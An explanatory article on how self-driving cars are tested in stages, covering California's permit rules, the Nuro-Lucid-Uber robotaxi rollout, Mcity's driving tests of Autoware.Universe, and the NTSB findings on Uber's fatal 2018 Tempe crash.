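# Staged testing of self-driving cars: test tracks, safety drivers, disengagement reports and driverless road trials

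## The stages of testing, and how one robotaxi went through them in California

Companies usually find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough for public traffic by testing it in stages, each closer to ordinary driving and with fewer protections than the last. Testing starts in computer simulation and moves to a track closed to the public. The car then drives on public roads with a trained person ready to take over, later on the same roads with nobody at the wheel, and finally in a paid service. The best-known cars to complete this process are robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. In the United States, Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Zoox, which Amazon owns, both sell robotaxi rides.

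A simulated crash hurts nobody, but simulation shows only how the software behaves in a model of the world. Testing on real streets gives better evidence, but a mistake there can kill someone who never agreed to take part. Companies and regulators have therefore settled on a sequence of stages in which good results at one stage allow testing to move to the next. How much each stage can establish depends a good deal on who sits in the car, which miles count, and who judges the results.

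### The vocabulary

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a human must supervise constantly and remains the driver. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions and hands over to a person when it cannot continue. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over as long as it stays within set limits, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. Today's robotaxis are Level 4.

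An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, so the term covers Levels 3 to 5. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules for test cars, includes in that task steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. The stated conditions (which roads, at what speeds, in what weather, at which hours) are the system's *operational design domain*. When a Level 4 car leaves that domain, or a part fails, it must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

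A *safety driver* sits in the driver's seat of a test car, watches the system and takes over when needed. A car is *driverless* when nobody in it has the job of driving or taking over. It may still carry passengers and get help from people elsewhere. California distinguishes two kinds of helper. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, such as a revised goal when it is stuck, while the car keeps driving itself. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time.

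A system's level describes what its makers designed it to do, not how well it does it. An unfinished Level 4 prototype with a safety driver aboard still counts as an autonomous test vehicle in California, so a company cannot avoid the permit process by keeping a person in the driver's seat. If a car's classification is unclear, the DMV may look at the company's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage.

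### What each stage adds, and who bears the risk

In simulation, a computer feeds the driving software recorded or invented traffic, and engineers see what the car would have done. They can run one near miss thousands of times with small changes, at no risk. But a good score means little if the model is unrealistic, for example if its pedestrians behave more sensibly than real ones or its camera never gets rain on the lens.

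In *closed-course testing*, developers drive a real car on a track closed to public traffic. Nuro (2025), a Californian developer of driving systems, describes its Las Vegas track, opened in 2021, as the link between simulation and the road. Its engineers check new behaviour there, with real sensors and the complete software, before trying it on public roads. They also stage events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on a street, such as a pedestrian stepping out of a hidden spot at night, an erratic cyclist, dead traffic signals or a construction zone.

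The track is also a sensible place to take the driver out for the first time. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, fitted a small fleet with backup power, computing, steering and braking before it ran trucks without drivers on a closed course. It also built an onboard system to detect and manage faults, since no human would be there to do it. Such tests can show whether the backups work when something breaks, but they are poor evidence of how often surprising things happen in a city, because engineers decide what happens on a track. Nuro tries to make its track tests more realistic by rearranging the course to match problems its cars have met in the field.

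Supervised road driving exposes the car to unscripted traffic. It is the first stage at which strangers bear some risk, and they rely on the safety driver's attention for protection. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its current rules, the safety driver has to monitor the road, the car's steering and braking, and how the system handles the situation. The state therefore screens safety drivers. Each must have held a valid licence for the past three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash, and must have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company has to train them in defensive driving, including practice at recovering from hazardous situations. These requirements don't prevent boredom, because the safety driver of a good test car must keep watching for long stretches without needing to act.

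The supervised stage also leaves a gap in the evidence. When the safety driver averts a danger by switching the car out of autonomous mode (a *disengagement*), nobody sees what the car would have done alone.

Driverless testing closes that gap but also removes the safety driver's protection. The car has to cope with its own failures and with people who expect to find a driver. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) gives the small example of a car waiting for a pedestrian at a right turn. A supervised car can already do this, but without a driver, the car must also explain the pause to a passenger in the back who has nobody to ask. The problem is more serious for firefighters and police officers. Since July 2026, California has required companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit to staff an emergency telephone line and answer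 calls within 30 seconds. They must also order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message.

The last step is *deployment*, in which a company offers its service to the public under a permit that isn't for testing. One difference is that a company testing in California may give the public free rides but may not charge for them. The larger difference is scale. A test fleet has dozens of cars, or perhaps a hundred, while a commercial fleet can have thousands, so failures too rare to appear in a year of testing may appear within a week. The risk per mile may well be lower than in early supervised driving, but the cars drive far more miles and pass far more people.

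### California's three permits

Companies do not need federal approval to test self-driving cars on American roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invites voluntary safety self-assessments but, according to the law firm Covington, neither approves nor comments on them. Axios reported in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that there were also no federal performance standards for such cars in August 2026, and that developers largely decided for themselves when a car was ready.

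Among the states, California has the most elaborate system. Under a 2012 state law, the DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, a second for driverless testing and a third for deployment. A company must get them in that order. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the third. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted a thorough revision of its rules, which also allowed automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, chiefly freight trucks, into the state.

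The revised text requires closed-course testing before any test on a public road. The company must test the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble each intended operational design domain "as closely as practicable", and must have "reasonably determined" that it is safe to test on public roads. The rule does not specify a distance or a list of manoeuvres, and it leaves the safety determination to the company.

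The table's figures for the road stages count only autonomous miles on public roads with a safety driver aboard. The company must drive these miles throughout the domain in which it wants to operate.

| Vehicle | Miles before a first driverless testing permit | Miles before a major change to that permit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (top speed above 20 and up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light | 50,000 | 25,000 |
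| Heavy freight (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000, of which up to 400,000 outside California | 250,000, of which up to 200,000 outside California |

The driverless phase requires the same mileage again, 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, as the department explained in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By Covington's count, a light vehicle therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before deployment, and a heavy one needs at least a million, including 200,000 in California.

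Driving 50,000 miles provides only weak statistical evidence of safety. If a car crashes at random at a steady rate, averaging one crash every 17,000 miles (little more than a year's driving for many Americans), its chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash is e to the power of −50,000/17,000, or about 5%. A crash-free record over that distance therefore rules out little more than a very bad driver. The rule also sets no maximum number of crashes or failures. The DMV judges the company's record using its collision reports for the past year, along with the system failures and hard-braking events that the department now collects in place of disengagements.

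The mileage rule also does not require new supervised miles after a software update, even if updates come every few weeks. It requires them for seven kinds of change to a driverless testing permit: a different automation level, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, new days or hours, the lifting of a restriction, and a new make or model of vehicle. A company may therefore complete its 50,000 miles with several successive versions of the software and then test a later one without a driver.

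A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is supposed to cover what test mileage cannot. Since April 2026, every applicant for a testing permit has had to submit a description of one. The safety case must cover hazards from parts that break ("functional safety") and hazards that arise when nothing breaks but the system misjudges the scene ("safety of the intended function"). It must also cover the risks peculiar to machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations. The rules add fourteen topics, from remote assistance to what the company does after a crash.

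California asks for a description of the evidence because the full evidence, in the DMV's words, "may be highly technical and voluminous". The department also declined to impose one standard, saying that no single overarching standard exists for automated driving. Each company therefore states which standards and methods it followed and why its evidence supports its conclusion. This suits a young technology, but it relies heavily on the skill of the official reading the description, who can find a missing argument in a summary more easily than a wrong measurement. The DMV may bring in outside experts to help.

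Before granting a deployment permit, the final stage of the process, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase that, as Covington points out, the rules do not define. The department can also reduce the size, area or hours of a company's test fleet, or require a safety driver to return to the car. Previously, its main options were to suspend a permit or leave it alone.

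Some provisions applied immediately, but the rules for emergency lines and clearance orders began on 1 July 2026, as did a procedure for police to cite a company for its car's traffic violation. The new monthly reports on failures and mileage became compulsory on 26 August, 120 days after the regulations took effect on 28 April.

A robotaxi company also needs permits to carry passengers from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees passenger transport. The new DMV rules do not change the CPUC's requirements.

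### The Lucid Gravity, 2025 to 2027

A recent example is a robotaxi version of the Gravity, a large electric SUV. Lucid builds the car, Nuro supplies the Level 4 driving system, and Uber will own the fleet and sell the rides through its app. The three companies announced the plan in July 2025.

The first test cars arrived that September. In October, people were still driving them manually, according to *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (Bloomberg, 2025). *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline. It dates the start of round-the-clock autonomous driving with a safety driver, in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston, to December 2025, though other accounts say January. In April 2026, Uber let its employees hail the cars, with a safety driver still in the front seat. The companies wanted to see how the software,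 the vehicle and the ride worked together, according to Electrek (2026). Nuro also obtained a CPUC permit to carry passengers free of charge with a safety monitor aboard.

The DMV then gave Nuro permission to test the Gravity driverless. Faisal dates this to May, but InsideEVs dates it to April in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*. According to Faisal, only six companies held such a permit in November, including Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. Engadget noted in *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* that Nuro already had a driverless permit for the R3, a small delivery vehicle. The DMV updated that permit to include the Gravity.

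Nuro first used it roughly six months later. Before removing the driver, the company went back to its Las Vegas track and ran the Gravity with nobody at the wheel, through encounters with pedestrians and with road users who ignored the right of way. It also ran large numbers of simulations. So the stages are less strictly sequential than the usual description suggests. A company that has driven on public roads for most of a year may return to the track, because the car is about to lose its human backup and a failure on the track will do the least harm.

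The delay also suggests that the cars were held back by Nuro's own approval process rather than by the permit. Nuro had the state's permission in the spring but didn't approve the cars itself until the autumn. The company says its systems go through dozens of validation categories before it approves them for driverless operation. Outsiders have little way to check such a decision. Axios made the same complaint about the whole industry when it reported that Zoox had published the framework behind its safety case.

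On 24 November 2026 the partners announced that Gravitys were driving on public roads with the front seat empty in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. A remote assistant monitors each driverless car. The cars in Houston still have safety drivers. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 cars are taking part, all with newer hardware and software than the cars in the supervised phase. The supervised miles were therefore driven by somewhat different machines, though the upgrades are presumably improvements. How far the results from those miles apply to the new cars depends on engineering analysis that the company keeps private.

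Uber's employees will be the first to ride in the empty cars. The partners had meant to carry paying customers before the end of 2026 but now plan to open to the public in the first quarter of 2027, with Houston to follow later that year. According to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*, they still needed a deployment permit from the DMV and a driverless ride-hailing permit from the CPUC before that opening. The mileage requirement should not be much of an obstacle. If the general minimum of 50,000 driverless miles applies, a fleet of 100 cars could cover it in about a week, with each car driving about 70 miles a day. Uber has committed to buying at least 35,000 Gravitys over six years, about 350 times the number now in the test.

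## Mcity: a mock town and a driving test for automated cars

California leaves the content of closed-course tests to each company, but engineers at the University of Michigan have spent years working out what a standard test should contain. Their test site is Mcity, a mock town in Ann Arbor that the university built with the state's transport department and industrial partners and opened in July 2015. Henry Liu (2023), in *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles*, calls it the world's first proving ground built for automated cars and "connected" cars, which exchange radio messages with each other and roadside equipment.

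The town has a 1,000-foot main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Because nobody lives there, engineers can repeat a dangerous encounter as often as they like. A robot platform carries a dummy child or a dummy car into the test car's path. The platform is low and sturdy, so a car that hits the dummy can roll over the platform without damaging it.

The track also gives testers an independent record of each test. On a public road, engineers reconstruct a near miss largely from the test car's own sensors, which may have missed the object involved. At Mcity, precise satellite receivers on the test car and the robot platform record their positions throughout.

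### From the ABC proposal to two tests

Three months after Mcity opened, the university was publicising the idea of a driving licence for cars. According to *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (2015), a car that its manufacturer trusted in all conditions except darkness and snow could take a test limited to the other conditions and receive a provisional licence. The full licence would follow once an upgraded car had passed an unrestricted test.

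Huei Peng, then Mcity's director, proposed a fuller plan in *Mcity ABC Test* (2019), ten months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. ABC stands for accelerated evaluation, behaviour competence and corner cases. Accelerated evaluation concentrates on following another car, changing lanes and turning left, which feature in seven of the ten most common crash situations. Behaviour competence covers a much wider range of ordinary driving. Peng's team compiled 50 scenarios from companies, researchers and Chinese authorities, then kept the 35 that matched major types of crash and would fit on Mcity's streets. Corner cases lie at the edge of the operational design domain, as when a pedestrian runs out while the car is at its top speed and its view is most obstructed.

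Peng wanted to pick the speeds and distances at random. Tests of automatic emergency braking use fixed values, so a manufacturer can tune a system to them and score well without knowing how it brakes at other speeds and distances. To keep the randomized test fair, every car would face the same number of hard, moderate and easy cases.

In *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, Peng (2020) explained how to grade the cases by difficulty, using data on how people brake. In data from 107 drivers and more than 110,000 miles, 99% of slowdowns were gentler than 0.23 g (g being the acceleration due to gravity), 99.9% were gentler than 0.41 g, and 99.99% were gentler than 0.65 g. Peng paired each figure with a reaction time to set the borders between grades. If a car could not avoid a crash even by reacting in 0.2 seconds and braking at 0.65 g, the case is impossible and the testers leave it out. The border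 between hard and moderate is based on 0.4 seconds and 0.41 g, and the one between moderate and easy on 0.6 seconds and 0.23 g.

By these figures, the borders are at about 8, 13.5 and 23 metres for a car travelling at 20 mph towards a pedestrian who steps out and stays in its path. A pedestrian 10 metres ahead would be a hard case, and one 6 metres ahead would be an impossible case.

Peng also wanted to grade what he called roadmanship, meaning driving that other people find normal. Safety would be graded pass or fail, and roadmanship with up to five stars. His team watched 2,000 left turns at one junction and found that no driver turned into a gap of less than 3 seconds, while every driver took a gap of more than 7.5 seconds. A car that waited through a 10-second gap would be safe, but it would hold up the traffic behind it and might tempt other drivers to take risks.

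At the first public demonstration, in June 2021, Mcity showed seven of the 50 scenarios, including a deer beyond a blind curve and a car door opening into traffic. In one run the car narrowly avoided hitting a pedestrian. Peng used similar examples to argue that avoiding a crash is not enough for a good mark.

Peng had kept simulation out of his exam because developers' simulators were often incompatible and closely guarded. By December 2023 Liu had taken over as director and was presenting a different scheme with two tests, both of which now use simulation heavily.

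### The Driver Licensing Test

The first test puts a car through set encounters, much as an examiner does with a learner driver. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) called it the Driver Licensing Test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) renamed it the Behavioral Competency Test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* and added a calculation of how many cases are enough.

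The published version tests 14 skills, from following another car to entering a roundabout. The team chose them to cover every common type of two-vehicle collision, as well as collisions with pedestrians. These types made up 63.3% of all crashes reported in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021.

In a cut-in test, for example, another car moves into the test car's lane from the next lane. The testers treat the test car as a black box and cannot set its speed, so they control the other car. They define each case by the gap and the difference in speed between the two cars at the start. To find out which combinations occur in real traffic, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic.

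For each combination, the testers calculate how hard the test car must brake to avoid a collision. They discard cases that require less than 0.27 metres per second squared as trivial, and those that require more than 7.06, about the limit for tyres on a dry road, as impossible. They grade the rest by how hard people braked in the recordings. About one driver in ten braked harder than 1.96, where medium risk begins, and one in a hundred braked harder than 4.41, where high risk begins.

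No one can test every combination, so the testers assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass others that are similar enough. They take a pass on a harder case to cover a narrower range of similar cases, so they space their cases more closely where the risk is high. They add cases until they are 95% confident that the car has the skill, which takes 36 cases for cut-ins.

That 95% is reliable only if the assumption behind it is correct. Driving software may handle one gap well and a slightly different gap badly, and Peng had warned in 2019 that nobody could predict which scenarios would behave in a simple way.

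The testers run each case three times because the car and the test equipment don't behave identically on every run. If the car has a collision in any run, it fails that skill and therefore the whole test. The testers also give each run one of five ratings, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, using measures such as the time between a pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car crossing it. Less than one second counts as aggressive, but a near miss does not fail the car. Excessive caution also earns a poor rating, because a car that brakes for no obvious reason risks being hit from behind.

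### The Driving Intelligence Test

The second test estimates how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. A set list of encounters cannot provide that figure, because the testers decide how often each encounter comes up. Driving on public roads and counting crashes would take far too long. People in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, and testers might have to drive a car hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver.

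The team therefore starts with a simulator called TeraSim, in which the other drivers behave like people in recorded traffic. Occasionally a simulated driver briefly overlooks one of its six nearest neighbours, and some of these lapses end in a crash. The engineers adjust how often each kind of mistake occurs until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the real one. The simulated traffic then produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is less impressive because the engineers had tuned the mistakes against crash statistics. They also had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds and waits at lights.

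Next, the program makes the traffic more dangerous. At every moment, for each move a nearby vehicle could make, it multiplies the probability of that move in normal traffic by the probability that the move would cause a crash with the test car. It then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the program raises the probability of its dangerous moves. The other vehicles keep driving normally.

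Crashes are now far too common, so the last step corrects for the change. Statisticians call the method *importance sampling*:

P(A) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × P(A | xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here A is a crash, and xᵢ is one of n simulated trips through the altered traffic. P(A | xᵢ) is the chance of a crash on that trip. If the testers record whether the car crashed, it is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight W is the trip's probability in natural traffic, P(x), divided by its probability in the altered traffic, q(x). A trip consists of a long series of moves by other drivers, so the program calculates this ratio for each move and multiplies the ratios.

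Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one lap in 10,000, and the test car crashes in a fifth of those cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000 laps. A thousand laps of natural traffic would probably contain no dangerous cut-in, so the car would appear never to crash. If the program instead stages the cut-in on one lap in ten, a thousand laps will contain about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, a raw rate of 2%. But the program has made cut-ins 1,000 times as common as in natural traffic, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001. Twenty crashes at 0.001 each, divided by 1,000 laps, give 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. Natural traffic would need about a million laps to produce the same 20 crashes.

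The estimated crash rate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously on one lap in 5,000, twice the simulated rate, the car's true crash rate is twice the estimate, and running more laps will not reveal the error. Without information about the test car's inner workings, the program estimates which moves are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in the car's place. It will therefore be slower to find a situation that confuses the software but would not trouble a person.

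A real car can take this test too. At Mcity, engineers match the simulated town to the physical one, including its traffic lights, and the car drives on empty streets while a computer simulates the traffic. They can add the virtual vehicles to the car's camera images or send their positions straight to its driving software. The virtual vehicles respond to the real car, and a collision with one causes no damage.

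### How Autoware.Universe did

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran both tests on Autoware.Universe, open-source Level 4 driving software that researchers use widely. Most of the testing took place in a simulated Mcity, in daylight and good weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph. The team gave the software the exact position of every road user instead of making it interpret sensor data, so perception errors cannot explain its mistakes.

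The software passed 6 of the 14 skills in the Driver Licensing Test, and so failed the test as a whole.

| Skill | Cases (three runs each) | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Follow another vehicle | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle drifting over | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
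| Respond to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right in front of it | 72 | 2.8% | Fail |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
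| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Fail |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |

The testers leave out the easy cases, so these percentages are much higher than they would be in normal traffic. The worst failures came when a pedestrian who had been walking along the roadside turned and crossed where there was no crosswalk. The car hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs, including 21 of the 27 that the testers had graded as low risk. It was travelling at 5 metres per second (11 mph), a speed from which hard braking stops a car in about two metres. In the runs that ended in a collision, it started between 6.6 and 23.7 metres from the crossing point. When the software did brake, it began 1.0 to 3.1 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out, and usually braked too gently. In five of the seven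 cases without a collision, the car reached the crossing point before the pedestrian did.

At a crosswalk, the same software began braking within 0.6 to 1.5 seconds and hit nobody in 150 runs. A tester who tried only crosswalks would have concluded that it could handle pedestrians.

The software's response to an oncoming car was no better. It never steered aside in any of the 153 runs. It avoided a collision in 44 of them, but 24 of those runs ended before the two cars had met. Similar cases also had opposite outcomes. Among cases that began 2.18 to 2.28 seconds from impact, the car avoided a collision in all three runs of one case and crashed in all nine runs of three others. Cases with the same time to impact can differ in speed and distance, so they may be less alike than they seem. Still, the pattern casts some doubt on the method's assumption that a car that passes one case will pass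 similar ones.

The driving was also unconvincing in some runs that counted as passes because the car touched nothing. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, the software drove past without stopping in a third of the runs, once with only 24 centimetres to spare. When it followed another car at a steady speed, it typically stayed 8.5 seconds behind, although the testers consider a gap of up to 2.2 seconds normal.

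In the Driving Intelligence Test, the software completed about 3,500 laps of the simulated town. After reweighting, its crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or about one every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 330,000 miles, a rate roughly a thousand times lower.

The laps also revealed problems that nobody had thought to list. At one small roundabout, when another car edged slightly into the software's path as it entered, the software planned a way around the car and then froze. It froze only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, which a set encounter would probably have missed. The developers fixed the fault after the Michigan team reported it. In another case, the car stopped on a green light and blocked the junction because the software expected a vehicle on the cross street to run a red light. The software did not account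 for traffic lights when predicting other drivers' movements.

The tests on the physical track were much smaller in scale. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe drove among virtual traffic and had the same sorts of crashes as in simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a system that a human must supervise. It had no collisions in ten cases involving either a car turning left across its path or a child-sized dummy crossing the road. That result is encouraging, but ten cases are few compared with the 132 that Autoware.Universe faced for the same two skills. Liu and colleagues present the track tests only as a demonstration that the method works with real cars.

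The Autoware.Universe results are also weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. The team chose the software because it was available, and acknowledges that it may not match systems such as Waymo's. The tests can evidently identify a bad driver, but it is much less certain that they could tell a good one from a very good one, because small errors in the simulated traffic would matter more when crashes are rare.

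### The argument over a national driving test

Liu wants the federal government to develop an exam of this kind and require cars to pass it before they use public roads. In *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024), he argues that American regulation is reactive, since companies vouch for their own cars and the government investigates after something serious has gone wrong. An exam would keep the worst cars off the road, as driving tests do with people, by checking, for instance, that a car can turn left without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu says that a company confident enough to deploy on a large scale should pass easily, and that a pass would make cities less inclined to resist its cars. He adds that Europe and China already require basic third-party tests.

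He has been flexible about whether the test should be mandatory, and in the same interview he accepted that a voluntary one might be enough. Later, he and Mcity's managing director, Greg McGuire, argued in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test* for a national standard under which manufacturers would pass the tests and then certify their own cars. Peng, who designed the ABC test, was content without a government mandate, according to Metromode's *By creating safety best practices, Mcity builds public trust in AVs*.

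Congress has been considering a different approach in the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that companies would not have to submit these documents routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. The law firm Holland & Knight noted in June 2026 that the House committee in charge of vehicle safety had left major provisions on automated vehicles out of the transport legislation it had passed so far.

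Developers may train their cars specifically to pass an official exam. Peng's answer was to keep the exact test cases secret and vary them, so that developers can't memorise them. Developers would still know which types of encounter to expect, but that may do little harm, because a car trained to handle every avoidable cut-in would have the ability the exam is meant to test. The National Academies see a similar benefit in demanding exams for human drivers, which may encourage learners to practise more.

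The exam covers only part of what a car meets on the road. The 14 skills correspond to fewer than two-thirds of local crashes, and the team tested them only in daylight and good weather. Stopping at red lights was the only traffic law on the exam. Peng wrote in 2019 that no test facility could control weather and lighting for a large number of scenarios, and that building one would cost too much. A developer of automated shuttles who called in Scientific American for a driving test conceded that no track is like the country's actual roads. Liu and colleagues respond that testers can add skills to the list, and that the Driving Intelligence Test finds faults that no list contains, as it did at the roundabout. But that test can only produce situations that its simulated drivers and streets allow, so it can't show how a car handles a flooded underpass unless someone has built one.

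Dummies and simulated drivers are also poor substitutes for people. In the cut-in test, the other car holds its speed whatever the test car does, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve back. The equipment available in 2019 could not imitate joggers who zigzag across the street, and using real joggers would be too dangerous. The simulated drivers do react, but their behaviour is copied from people driving among other human drivers. Peng suspected that some drivers bully automated cars, which recordings of ordinary traffic would not show. Liu and colleagues accept that a gap remains between simulation and reality, and hope to narrow it with better models of human behaviour and more realistic simulated sensor data, which would also test a car's vision.

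Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, has a more basic objection to the comparison with a learner's exam. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), he points out that a human licence depends on age as well as skill. Examiners assume that a sixteen-year-old has some maturity of judgement, which is why a twelve-year-old who drives very well still cannot get a licence. They cannot assume the same of software, and a short exam cannot supply the missing evidence. Even for people, current licensing exams are not strong predictors of driving safety, according to the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers*.

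Liu concedes that no test could prevent every crash and describes his exam as a minimum standard. It is reasonable as a first hurdle, because software that hits a pedestrian at 11 mph in four runs out of five should not be on a public road, and this exam would keep it off. But a pass is much weaker evidence that a car is ready to drive without a safety driver.

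## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe, 2018: when the safety driver is the safeguard

When a prototype moves from the track to public roads, its safety driver has to catch the mistakes that earlier tests missed. That protection failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Herzberg's death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to Newsday (2023).

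The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates crashes to determine their causes, not to assign legal fault. It had unusually good evidence in this case because the car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software interpreted the data and where Vasquez was looking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines these recordings into a timeline.

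### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing a wide, street-lit avenue where there was no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The speed limit was 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | About 44 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
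| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | New label: "other" (an unknown object), stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New label: vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle, now moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The label switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New label: bicycle, stationary |
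| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle, now moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | New label: "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | New label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | About 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

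The software first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, several times the distance the car needed to stop. But it predicted an object's path from its past positions and where things of that type usually go, and whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road, but until a second and a half before the crash, the software kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

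Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross the road outside crosswalks. The software could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on this route, which the fleet had driven about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. That experience had not led Uber to fix the gap, even though the distance was more than ten times the supervised mileage California now requires of a light vehicle before driverless testing. A track test might have exposed the gap much sooner. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course, where it trained safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers.

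Uber had restricted emergency braking, the software's last safeguard, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software held off braking for one second. During this "action suppression" it checked the hazard while the safety driver, who received no alert, was supposed to take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

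The lost second probably made only a modest difference to the impact speed. At the permitted rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to the maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking at once within Uber's limits would have taken about 8 mph off the car's speed. By then it was too late to avoid the crash, because the software had failed during the preceding four seconds to predict Herzberg's path.

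### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warns of collisions and brakes for pedestrians and cyclists. This system switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies told investigators this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

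Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

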